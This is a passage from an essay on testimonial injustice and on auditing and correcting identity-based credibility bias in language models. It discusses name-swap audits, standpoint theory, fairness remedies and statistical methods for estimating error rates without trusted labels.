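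Philosophers disagree about whether content prejudice causes testimonial injustice. Dembroff and Whitcomb count it as a different kind of epistemic injustice, while Lowe includes it because the speaker still gets less belief than they are owed. Lowe accepts that people would then constantly wrong one another, but says most of the wrongs are trivial, such as giving a statement a credence of 0.60 when it deserves 0.65. That is less reassuring when one system underrates every report of a certain kind by the same amount.

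### Prejudices that cancel out

Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, describes a hearer whose two prejudices cancel out. Kelly is a Black lawyer who went to Eton and Oxford and has an upper-class accent. Kelly tells a colleague, Alex, that a defendant must be withholding information. Alex underrates Black people and overrates upper-class people by equal amounts, and so believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

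By Fricker's definition, Alex does Kelly no testimonial injustice, because Kelly suffers no credibility deficit. Luzzi disagrees, and compares Alex with Parker, another colleague, who reaches the same belief without prejudice. Alex has behaved worse than Parker, and having a second prejudice doesn't excuse the first.

Kelly will never notice, but Luzzi denies that this makes the treatment just. Someone who steals your passwords and offers them for sale has wronged you even if nobody buys them. Alex also did not avoid injustice by luck, because another of Alex's moral flaws offset the racial prejudice.

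It is debatable whether Kelly has the same kind of complaint as Tom Robinson. But an auditor should care about Alex's prejudices anyway, because they don't cancel out for everyone. Suppose the evidence warrants a credence of 0.80 for each of four speakers, and a system shares both of Alex's prejudices:

| Speaker | Upper-class accent | Ordinary accent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Black | 0.80 | 0.70 |

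Comparing Kelly with a white colleague who has an ordinary accent would show no gap, and checking the system's belief in Kelly against the evidence would show nothing wrong. But changing one cue at a time shows that race lowers belief by 0.10 and the accent raises it by 0.10. Auditors who use names can easily miss this, since a name may suggest both a race and a class.

An exact balance between two prejudices may be rare. Luzzi replies that a rough balance is enough, and that most people belong to many groups, so several prejudices may offset one another. Testing for this takes a lot of work because each added two-valued cue doubles the number of versions, so five cues require 32 versions of each statement. An auditor can reduce the work by giving each copy a random mix of cues and estimating each cue's average effect, but this makes it harder to find effects that appear only in particular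 combinations.

Two reactions to the same cue can cancel out too, as they did for the Black professor in Arnold and colleagues' urn experiment.

### Six stops without cause

In the examples so far, the audit missed a real problem, but it can also find a gap when nothing is wrong. Suppose a city asks residents about policing and receives this statement: "I have been stopped by police six times this year without cause." An auditor submits it twice, attributing it once to a Black man and once to a white man.

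If the police stop Black men far more often, the two copies do not deserve equal belief. Say that 2% of the city's Black men and 0.1% of its white men have had this experience. Say also that a man who has had it is 1,000 times as likely to send the complaint as one who has not, whatever his race. The odds that the complaint is true are then

- for the Black man, (0.02/0.98) × 1,000, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95;
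- for the white man, (0.001/0.999) × 1,000, or about 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50.

A system that followed this evidence perfectly would fail the audit by 0.45, while one that gave both men 0.70 would pass despite giving the Black man a credibility deficit.

The white man may also be telling the truth. If the system stopped at 0.50, he could make the same objection as Arthur, the self-taught accountant whom Simon judged by his group. The system can address this by asking both men for more information. If both supply dates and places that match police records, and such a match is 50 times as likely when the complaint is true, the probabilities rise from 0.95 and 0.50 to 0.999 and 0.98, and the gap shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.02.

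Records may still provide little evidence of whether the stop was "without cause". The man knows what he was doing when the officer stopped him, but he may not know that the officer was looking for someone who matched his description.

### Standpoint theory and deference

*Standpoint theory* holds that people with less power are often better placed to understand how power works. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace it to Karl Marx, who thought workers could see their exploitation more clearly than capitalists could. Feminist philosophers later made similar arguments about women.

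Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of a contractor hired to make a city block accessible to disabled people. The contractor is the official expert but, if not disabled, may know less about what the block needs than someone who uses a wheelchair there. Toole says a person has an *epistemic advantage* on a question if they are more likely to be right because they have more evidence or use it more competently. Marginalized people can have both advantages, because they have experiences that others lack and often have to anticipate how powerful people see things, while powerful people seldom need to do the same for them. Wu's simulations model a related advantage, held by people who learn from everyone's results while others ignore theirs.

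Oppressed people don't have this advantage automatically. They may accept a false picture of their own situation, for example. Toole also distinguishes the advantage from a *standpoint*, a critical understanding that people have to work for by comparing experiences and looking for patterns. Someone who has done this may recognize sexual harassment where others see harmless flirtation. Members of dominant groups can achieve a standpoint too, so an aggregator can't infer from a person's group whether that person has one.

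Some philosophers conclude that people outside a marginalized group should defer to its members about their experiences. Tilton and Toole discuss an example from Pearlman and Williams, in which a non-binary person says that marking gender-neutral bathrooms with mermaids or aliens is harmful. Pearlman and Williams think a listener who isn't non-binary has at least a presumptive duty to accept the claim, even if the speaker gives no reasons.

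This rule has some merit, since it guards against demanding proof from people who are already believed too little. But Tilton and Toole argue that a listener who only defers stops inquiring. The listener won't understand why the signs are harmful, so they can't explain it to anyone else or recognize a similar harm elsewhere. Habitual deference also leaves marginalized people to do all the work of getting things right. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns that it mostly amplifies a group's best-placed members, because they are the ones already taking part in the discussion. A consultation has the same problem if only residents with time to spare reply.

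Tilton and Toole would instead give marginalized people's testimony special weight on subjects where their position is relevant, and treat a surprising claim as a reason to investigate. This is also easier to put into a formula than full deference, which treats each speaker as certain to be right and so gives no answer when two members of the group contradict each other. If each speaker gets a high but finite weight, the two statements cancel out and the question stays open. A system that reads each response once can't investigate a surprising claim, but it can pass the claim to officials who can.

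### Separating experience from trust

*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (Cardiff University, 2024) treats group membership as a stand-in for the things that produce an epistemic advantage: experience, incentives to understand oppression, and contact with others who have suffered it. If two people belong to the same minority but only one has faced discrimination, an inquirer who knows this should ask the one who has faced it first. Direct information about someone's experience "greatly (but not completely)" replaces information about their group, much as the dates and places nearly closed the gap between the two men.

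An auditor can use this to test whether a system treats identity as a clue to experience or simply distrusts the speaker. In the policing example, the auditor would submit three statements under both descriptions:

1. the bare complaint about six stops;
2. the same complaint with dates and places that match police records;
3. a report that members of both groups are equally able to make, such as one about a broken streetlight.

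If the system uses identity only as a clue to experience, it should believe the bare complaint more when it comes from the Black man. The gap should almost disappear when both men supply the same details, and there should be no gap for the streetlight. If the system believes the Black man less in any of the three cases, greater experience can't explain it. If it believes both men equally about the streetlight, it may still be prejudiced about policing, since prejudice against a speaker can depend on the subject.

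The size of the first gap also matters. A system that gave the Black man 0.60 and the white man 0.50 would favor the Black man and still rate him much less credible than it should. To detect this, the auditor would need a good estimate of how often police actually stop each group without cause, which police records alone are unlikely to provide.

### Changing race while all else stays the same

The second statement in that test assumes that identical details mean the same thing whoever supplies them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reject assumptions of this kind. They describe a prosecutor reading the files of a Black and a white arrestee, both with no previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black arrestee's clean record is surprising and the white arrestee's is not.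 If both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white arrestee seems out of place. In each case, the files share a detail but differ in how unusual that detail seems to the prosecutor.

On this view, race is a social position that affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so nobody can change it and leave the rest alone. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. Asking what would have happened to someone of another race therefore can't establish discrimination without an account of what the racial categories mean and what fairness requires.

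Other work applies the objection to algorithms. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, which undermines attempts to separate its direct and indirect effects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of race. This is a serious problem for Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, which requires a model of how a person's life would have differed if they had belonged to another group.

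A name swap changes much less. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that such experiments change only a signal of race. Nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, but a researcher can change what buyers are told about it and see whether they offer more. Similarly, researchers sent employers résumés that matched except for the names, which did not require imagining anyone living a different life. They found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

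Weinberger admits that this works only if the experimenter can isolate the signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this doesn't prove that viewers of the real debate had no bias against women. The producers could have changed the smile to suit a man, but then they would have had to consider every other gesture too. Weinberger thinks that when the list of signals has no clear end, there is no longer a clear answer to what gender caused.

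Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend the stronger conclusion that a name swap can measure the effect of race itself. They compare race to the color red, which comes in shades such as crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say the redness causes the pecking, although nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Race may likewise consist of more specific features, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. The swap measures the effect of race if changing only the name has about the same effect as changing the features that make up someone's race. Mossé and colleagues want researchers to state this assumption so that others can challenge it.

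The assumption often looks doubtful for language models, because a model can react differently to different cues for the same group, as Haq and Saldías's test and the urn experiment both showed. When it does, no single cue can stand for race as a whole.

The best reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann is therefore that an auditor can report that replacing one name with another halved a complaint's influence, but should not report that race did. This result doesn't depend on any theory of race, and it is useful because people with the second name will send the city complaints. A system that reads written comments is closer to an employer reading résumés than to a debate audience, since the auditor controls everything the system receives.

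That reply still doesn't show that the difference is unjust. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state their assumptions about what race means and how people ought to be treated in light of it, though they do not oppose empirical tests of discrimination. The six police stops support their request, because the evidence in those cases warranted a large gap.

### What each audit result supports

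| Result | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the speaker's cue makes no difference | The system treats these cues alike on these statements | Whether it is prejudiced about content, other subjects or other cues, and whether equal belief is warranted |
| There is a gap on a subject both groups are equally placed to know about | The cue causes a credibility deficit, a credibility excess or both | Which speaker the system misjudges, and whether prejudice is the cause |
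| The speaker with more relevant experience gets more belief, and the gap nearly closes when both supply the same details | The system uses identity as a clue to experience | Whether the original gap was the right size |
| The speaker with more relevant experience gets less belief, even with the same details | The system distrusts the speaker or interprets the details differently | Which of these is happening |
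| Changing whom the claim is about lowers belief, although both kinds of claim are true equally often | Content prejudice | Whether the checks that established how often each is true were themselves fair |
| Two cues have opposite effects that cancel out when combined | The system misjudges people who have only one of the cues | Whether it also wrongs people who have both |

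## Correcting a bias that has been measured

Suppose the city's audit finds that a report of missing buses has an influence of 0.12 under a majority name and 0.06 under a name common in the immigrant community, although both groups can see equally well whether a bus comes. The city could change what the model reads, how it is trained or what happens to its output. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from hiring and medicine, where researchers measured decisions. It shows whether a remedy stops a cue such as a name from affecting those decisions, but is less informative about whether people are then believed as much as they deserve.

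### Hiding the name

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 Japanese résumés, each under twelve male and twelve female names. On a ten-point scale, the models scored résumés with female names 0.16 points higher on average. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed almost all of this difference because it made the male and female versions identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. A resident whose comment was refused after such a replacement would be worse off than if their name had been left in.

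Real comments also contain clues to the writer's identity that a name filter leaves in. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of different groups to anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from these details almost perfectly, and the languages alone were enough. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese and white men tended to rank highest, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women lowest. Some hobbies may indicate a person's skills, but four models also compared résumés that differed only in the language listed, for jobs that required no particular language. All four chose the Chinese version most often.

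Hiding identity can also remove information that the model needs. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, then swapped each patient's gender and first name and counted how often the rating changed. Removing name, gender and age cut this rate from 11.7% to 0.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its ratings as often as before, but no longer tended to rate women as less urgent. For Nemotron 3 Super, the rate rose from 43.8% to 63.5%, and its agreement with the hospital's ratings fell by half. Without these details, the two versions of each case should have been nearly identical, so Nemotron's ratings may simply be unstable, but Young and Matthews measured random variation only for Gemini.

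In the earlier example of six police stops, the evidence supported a belief of 0.95 in the Black man's complaint and 0.50 in the white man's. If the city has equal numbers of Black and white men, a system that can't see race should assign a belief of about 0.91 to both complaints. That is right on average, because most such complaints come from Black men, but it is slightly too low for the Black man's complaint and much too high for the white man's.

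### Telling the model to ignore identity

An instruction is easy to add and leaves the text intact. Huijzer and Chen tried several on loan, visa and similar decisions in English and Dutch. The best one combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. It reduced the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27% on average, so a gap of 10 points would shrink to about 7. Instructions worked better when the text stated a person's identity than when only a name suggested it. Huijzer and Chen also tried instructions for summaries but did not report the effects, because they had found so little bias to reduce.

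Earlier studies of hiring had found that instructions could remove bias almost entirely. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for simple prompts, using four anti-bias instructions. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates returned, reaching 12 percentage points in some settings. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favored Black over white candidates and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from one company's description.

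Asking for reasoning removed the gap for three commercial models in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

In most newer studies, instructions did not reliably reduce bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues told models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender, but this did not significantly reduce bias. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models still marked down informal and non-standard English after being prompted not to. In *MIRAGE*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested six leading models on matched cases involving Muslims and non-Muslims. Prompt changes suppressed bias in direct answers, but a gap of 9 to 22 points largely remained when the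 models acted as agents in tasks such as screening job applicants.

Instructions can even make the bias worse. The table shows how often three of Young and Matthews's models changed a patient's urgency rating after the swap.

| Model | No remedy | Name, gender and age hidden | Fairness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
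| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% |

The instruction made Gemini's changes less one-sided. Gemini underrated the female version 1.34 times as often as the male version without the instruction, and 1.10 times as often with it. But the rating still changed for as many individual patients as it did without the instruction.

### Adding the discount back

If names from the immigrant community lower a report's influence by 0.06, the city could add 0.06 to every report with such a name. Few researchers seem to have tested this correction on language models, but it is easy to see where it would go wrong.

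Adding the average gap back to every rating works only if the model underrates everyone in the group by the same amount. In the urn experiment, the OpenAI model whose average rating was about 0.09 lower for Black reporters had rated some of them at 0.50 and the rest at about 0.85. Adding 0.09 to each rating would raise them to 0.59 and about 0.94. The correct rating was 0.80, so the first group's ratings would still be far too low and the second group's would be even further too high.

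The discount also varies with the setting. A designer who measured it with Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts would have found almost nothing to correct and missed the gap that appeared with realistic prompts. In Mohammad and Sheikh's tests, bias grew by 18% to 27% when the models retrieved news about a recent conflict, so a correction measured before a conflict could be too small once the models retrieve news about it.

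A more careful version, *calibration*, adjusts each group's scores to match how often its members turn out to be right. This requires known outcomes, and it can miss a gap that shows up in a swap. Among patients DeepSeek placed at the same urgency level, the hospital admitted women and men at rates that differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, so calibration would have changed very little. Yet when Young and Matthews swapped the patient's gender and name, DeepSeek underrated the female version more than twice as often as the male one. Both results can be true because calibration compares different patients, while a swap compares two versions of the same patient.

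The city could also run every report under both names and average the results. Each report would then have an influence of 0.09, whoever sent it. This removes the effect of the name without anyone having to estimate a discount, but it doubles the computation and does not remove any effect of dialect.

### Retraining on swapped pairs

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They showed that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for highly rated answers, made answers better overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The *reward model*, the software that rates the answers, contributed to this by giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

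Their method adds a penalty for unequal treatment. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average scores of the answers to the two versions of a prompt, the penalty is

½ × (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)².

Training then lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. To keep the reward model's own bias out of the comparison, the researchers rewrite the answers given to a man as if they were for a woman, score them alongside the answers she received, and do the same in reverse. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality.

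The penalty applies only where identity is irrelevant to the task, and the models reportedly still adapt their answers where it matters. However, someone has to decide when identity is relevant. If the people labeling the pairs decided that race is irrelevant to a complaint about police stops, the training would teach the model to ignore useful evidence.

Developers can also intervene earlier, by randomly swapping references to race and gender in the text from which a model first learns. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that this reduces bias in small models. Randomly swapping references to the two housing estates could similarly help in the earlier example, where clerks dismissed 40% of one estate's complaints about damp and 20% of the other's. If the estates sent equal numbers of complaints, the model would learn to expect clerks to dismiss 30% from each. It would then treat the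 two estates' tenants equally, but the clerks' unfounded dismissals would still count against all of them.

### Editing the model's picture of identity

A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track race or gender. Karvonen and Marks found such a pattern by averaging the numbers for texts about each group and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction, *u*. If *v* is the model's internal state and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edit replaces *v* with

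*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) × *u*.

If one group averages 4 along this direction and the other averages −2, the edit sets every input's value along the direction to 1 and changes nothing else about the input.

In four open models, editing the model's internals reduced the gaps in realistic hiring tests to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when only a college affiliation suggested a candidate's race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This reduction in bias is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but a city that rents access to a commercial model usually can't make such edits.

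Results from medicine are less encouraging. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features people can label. When they asked a small model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Switching off the feature most associated with Black identity reduced this to 46%, while an instruction reduced it only to 64%. But on five more realistic tests, including decisions about pain medication, switching off race features had no effect in three and little in the other two. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases race may be entangled with medical concepts, so removing one would damage the other. Their models and type of edit also differed from those of Karvonen and Marks, and either difference could explain the weaker results.

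A model that treats racial groups equally may still carry information about race that can affect its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes open models that approved matched applications at equal rates, even though their internal signal for race grew stronger from layer to layer. Amplifying that signal reversed some decisions. This may help explain why a bias that seemed to be gone can return when the context changes.

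Karvonen and Marks's edit could also distort testimony, because it applies to every word, including those that describe what happened. If a resident reports that a driver let white passengers board and left Black passengers at the stop, race is the substance of the complaint. Blurring race could blur the complaint too, and tests on résumés would not reveal the problem.

### Reserving space in a summary

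For summaries, the city could guarantee each group some space. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule from voting theory called *justified representation*. If a large enough group agrees on an opinion, the selection must include an opinion they approve of. In the standard version, a group is large enough if it makes up at least one *k*th of the participants, where *k* is the number of opinions selected.

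With 1,000 residents and a summary of seven opinions, a group needs 143 members to claim a place. The three wheelchair users who know that the station ramp is too steep could claim one only if the summary listed at least 334 opinions. Two popular opinions may also be enough to satisfy the rule, leaving the other five places unconstrained. A stricter version requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people, but the selected opinions may still repeat one another.

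Simply asking for equal attention seems to achieve little. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, told five models to give equal attention to every speaker in European Parliament debates, and this had no effect on bias. Having the models summarize each speech separately, noting its issues, positions, arguments and proposals, before combining the results worked better. It made the models less likely to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. But they still represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-center parties still fared better. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, had more success with the wording of prompts. Presenting the task in terms of frequencies made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

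Guaranteed space also wouldn't stop a summary from presenting night workers' reports as mere feelings.

### Equal and still wrong

All these remedies aim to make the system treat two groups alike, but swapping a speaker's group doesn't show how much the system should believe either group. Suppose a system treats speakers from group A as 80% reliable and those from group B as 50%, when the evidence warrants 65% for both. Raising group B to 80% would make the treatment equal, but the system would then trust both groups too much.

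| Correction | Belief in A | Belief in B | Gap | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Raise B to A's level | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Lower A to B's level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Raise B to the warranted level | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Move both to the warranted level | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising B to 0.80 closes the gap, so the system would now pass the audit. But both judgments are wrong, and the average error is as large as before. B's members now have a credibility excess instead of a credibility deficit.

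That exchange still does some good. If a speaker from A and a speaker from B disagree about whether a bus came, the original system gives A's account a probability of 0.80. Once the system assigns both groups the same reliability, whatever the level, it gives each account 0.50, as it should. The level matters when several people agree. If three speakers from B independently say the bus didn't come, a system that starts from even odds and treats each speaker as 80% reliable will be 98% sure they are right, although the evidence supports only about 86%.

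The fourth row shows why the excess has to come down too. B now gets exactly the belief the evidence warrants, but in a dispute between one speaker from each group, the system still favors A with a probability of 0.68. *Adjust Both* argues that this half-correction can also harm the person it was meant to help. Someone who gets a fair hearing and still loses to a speaker with an undeserved advantage may start to doubt their own judgment.

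Averaging the two groups' levels would work in this example only because 0.65 happens to lie halfway between 0.50 and 0.80. If the evidence warranted 0.80 for both groups, moving both to 0.65 would wrongly lower A's level and still leave B's too low. Demir and colleagues' penalty is zero whenever the two groups share a level, so it doesn't distinguish the right shared level from a wrong one. For missing buses, the city could check a sample of reports against the company's records. Where it has no trusted answers, it would need statistical methods that work without them.

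### Corrections that overshoot

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favored women, by as much as 5.8 points.

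Developers may have overcorrected when they trained their models against the old bias. Gao and colleagues think their results fit this explanation, and Huijzer and Chen suggest something similar for theirs. Neither study tested the training, and Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023.

A correction can remain in place after the bias it was meant to offset has disappeared or reversed. An earlier OpenAI model had a 2.12-point gap in favor of white-sounding names, GPT-4o mini had a 0.61-point gap in favor of Black-sounding names, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. An employer who added 2.12 points to Black applicants' scores to offset the first model's bias, and kept doing so after switching to GPT-4o mini, would have created a gap of about 2.7 points in favor of Black applicants. The result for GPT-5.4 mini is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used a short, fixed prompt, and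 Karvonen and Marks found that models that show no bias in such tests can still show it when the prompt contains more detail.

A model can favor a group on one measure and disadvantage it on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. Penalizing women's ratings would correct the first bias but could worsen the second. The needed correction also depends on which cue biases the model. The AI judges tested by Marioriyad and colleagues favored older authors but showed no consistent preference by gender, so a bonus for women would have created a new bias.

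In Ahsan and Wallace's tests, a one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced bias in four of five tasks. In the fifth, it made the model noticeably more likely to describe white patients as at risk of cocaine abuse. The city should therefore repeat its audit after every correction and every change of model. It should also record how much credibility the system gives each group, because the gap between groups would not reveal that a correction had given both too much.

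## Statistical methods that need no trusted answers

For many complaints, unlike those about missing buses, the city has no records to check. Suppose it knows only that earlier hearers believed 60% of the claims made by one group of residents, A, and 40% of those made by another, B. A model trained on this history will probably learn to believe A more readily. But the history doesn't include how often each group was right, so the city can't tell from it whether B has suffered a credibility deficit.

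### One record, several explanations

If A is right 60% of the time, and hearers believe 90% of its true claims and 15% of its false ones, they believe 60% of what A says (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6). At least three explanations fit B's figure.

| Explanation | How often B is right | B's true claims believed | B's false claims believed | All B's claims believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, one-third discount | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
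| Lower accuracy, no discount | 33% | 90% | 15% | 40% |
| Some of each | 47% | 72% | 12% | 40% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because hearers would go on believing 40% of B's claims under every row. Even if the first row is correct, hearers might be treating B properly and giving A a credibility excess.

Choosing between these rows requires an assumption that isn't in the record. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as a college applicant's perseverance, from what an admissions office can measure, such as test scores. One worldview, *what you see is what you get*, holds that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. The other, *we're all equal*, holds that groups have nearly the same qualities,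 so any large gap in their scores comes from how those qualities are measured.

Each worldview justifies a different rule. If the measurements are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar scores similarly. If the groups are equal, giving them the same spread of outcomes avoids discrimination. For the city, the first worldview means leaving B's credibility unchanged, and the second means raising it until the system accepts both groups' testimony equally often.

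Wrongly treating a recorded difference between groups as real does harm, and so does wrongly dismissing it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, although police are much more likely to arrest members of one of them for the same crime. A model that used arrests as the measure of reoffending would treat that group as more dangerous. Friedler and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which two groups really do differ and equal outcomes are unfair to the one that performs better.

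*We're all equal* can also be a policy rather than a belief. A college may accept that groups differ, but blame the difference on poor schools and decide to ignore it. That is a reasonable way to allocate college places, but it doesn't work for testimony. If one group's reports about buses are wrong more often, even for innocent reasons, believing both groups equally will mislead the city about its buses.

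Economists have a similar problem when they try to explain discrimination. An employer who offers women lower wages may dislike women, correctly believe that these applicants are less productive, or falsely believe it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that many different combinations of dislike and belief produce the same decisions. Yet of the 105 studies of discrimination they found in ten economics journals, only seven tested whether the decision makers' beliefs were accurate.

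### Two tests and two populations

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test for a disease when no perfect test exists to compare it with. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) presents a way to do this with two imperfect tests. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

There are six unknowns: how often each test misses the disease, how often each raises a false alarm, and how common the disease is in each population. Each population supplies four frequencies, for people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. These add up to 100%, so three of them are independent, which makes six in all. The share of people who test positive on both, for example, is

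*θ*(1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂) + (1 − *θ*)*α*₁*α*₂,

where *θ* is the share who have the disease, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the two tests' miss rates, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are their false-alarm rates. With six equations and six unknowns, researchers can usually solve for all of them.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were infected, and that one test missed 3.4% of infections and the other 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had put these miss rates at 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

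The equations normally have a second solution, in which the sick and healthy people are swapped and the tests are usually wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that at least one test is better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a language model's error rates from its repeated judgments of the same items, and makes a similar assumption that the model accepts true items more often than false ones. The smallest model in the study met this condition on one test by accepting 88% of true items and 79% of false ones, but a majority vote of its answers would accept most of the false items.

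To use the method on testimony, the city could have two judges, human or AI, decide separately which claims to believe. The claims from groups A and B would be the two populations. But the method assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate in both populations, and a judge who is prejudiced against B rejects more of B's true claims than of A's. (Hui and Walter suggest men and women as possible populations, which is less risky for a skin test than for a judge of testimony.)

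The method also assumes that the two judges err independently, which is unlikely if they share a prejudice. Suppose they share it so completely that they always agree, believing the same 60% of A's claims and the same 40% of B's. Once the mirror-image solution is ruled out, the equations have only one solution, in which both judges are flawless, A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. This result would give the city statistical support for the prejudice it was trying to detect.

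Less complete overlap in mistakes does similar damage. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that when two of three observers make the same mistakes, those two appear more accurate than they are and the third appears less accurate. An unprejudiced judge working beside two prejudiced ones could therefore look like the worst of the three, as the night workers did under the Dawid–Skene method.

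The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that the method is better than treating one flawed medical test as the truth, even when the tests' errors are not independent.

### Trying the method on AI

In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) applied the Hui–Walter method to two simple machine-learning models that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used women and men as the two populations. They knew the true incomes, so they could check the estimates.

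| | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First model's false alarms | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Second model's false alarms | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| First model's misses | 39% | 55% |
| Second model's misses | 21% | 48% |

The estimates made both models look much more accurate than they were, although the researchers had trained them on different columns of the data to keep their errors separate. The errors may have overlapped anyway, or the models may have made different errors for women and men. Estimates for a set of breast tumors were closer to the true accuracy.

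Vaccine researchers have a way around the second of these problems. A vaccine can change how cattle respond to a tuberculosis test, so Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, let the error rates differ between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. They split two populations by vaccination into four, which gave them 12 unknowns and 12 independent frequencies. The city could likewise split each group's claims by bus route, if some routes produce a much larger share of true claims than others. The calculation would then allow for a judge being harder on B, but it would still require the judges' errors to be independent within each group.

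Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax that requirement too. Their method combines labels from three or more sources, such as different language models, and requires the sources' errors to be independent only among texts with similar features. If those features include dialect, a bias against a dialect that all the models share need not distort the result, provided their remaining errors are independent. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts.

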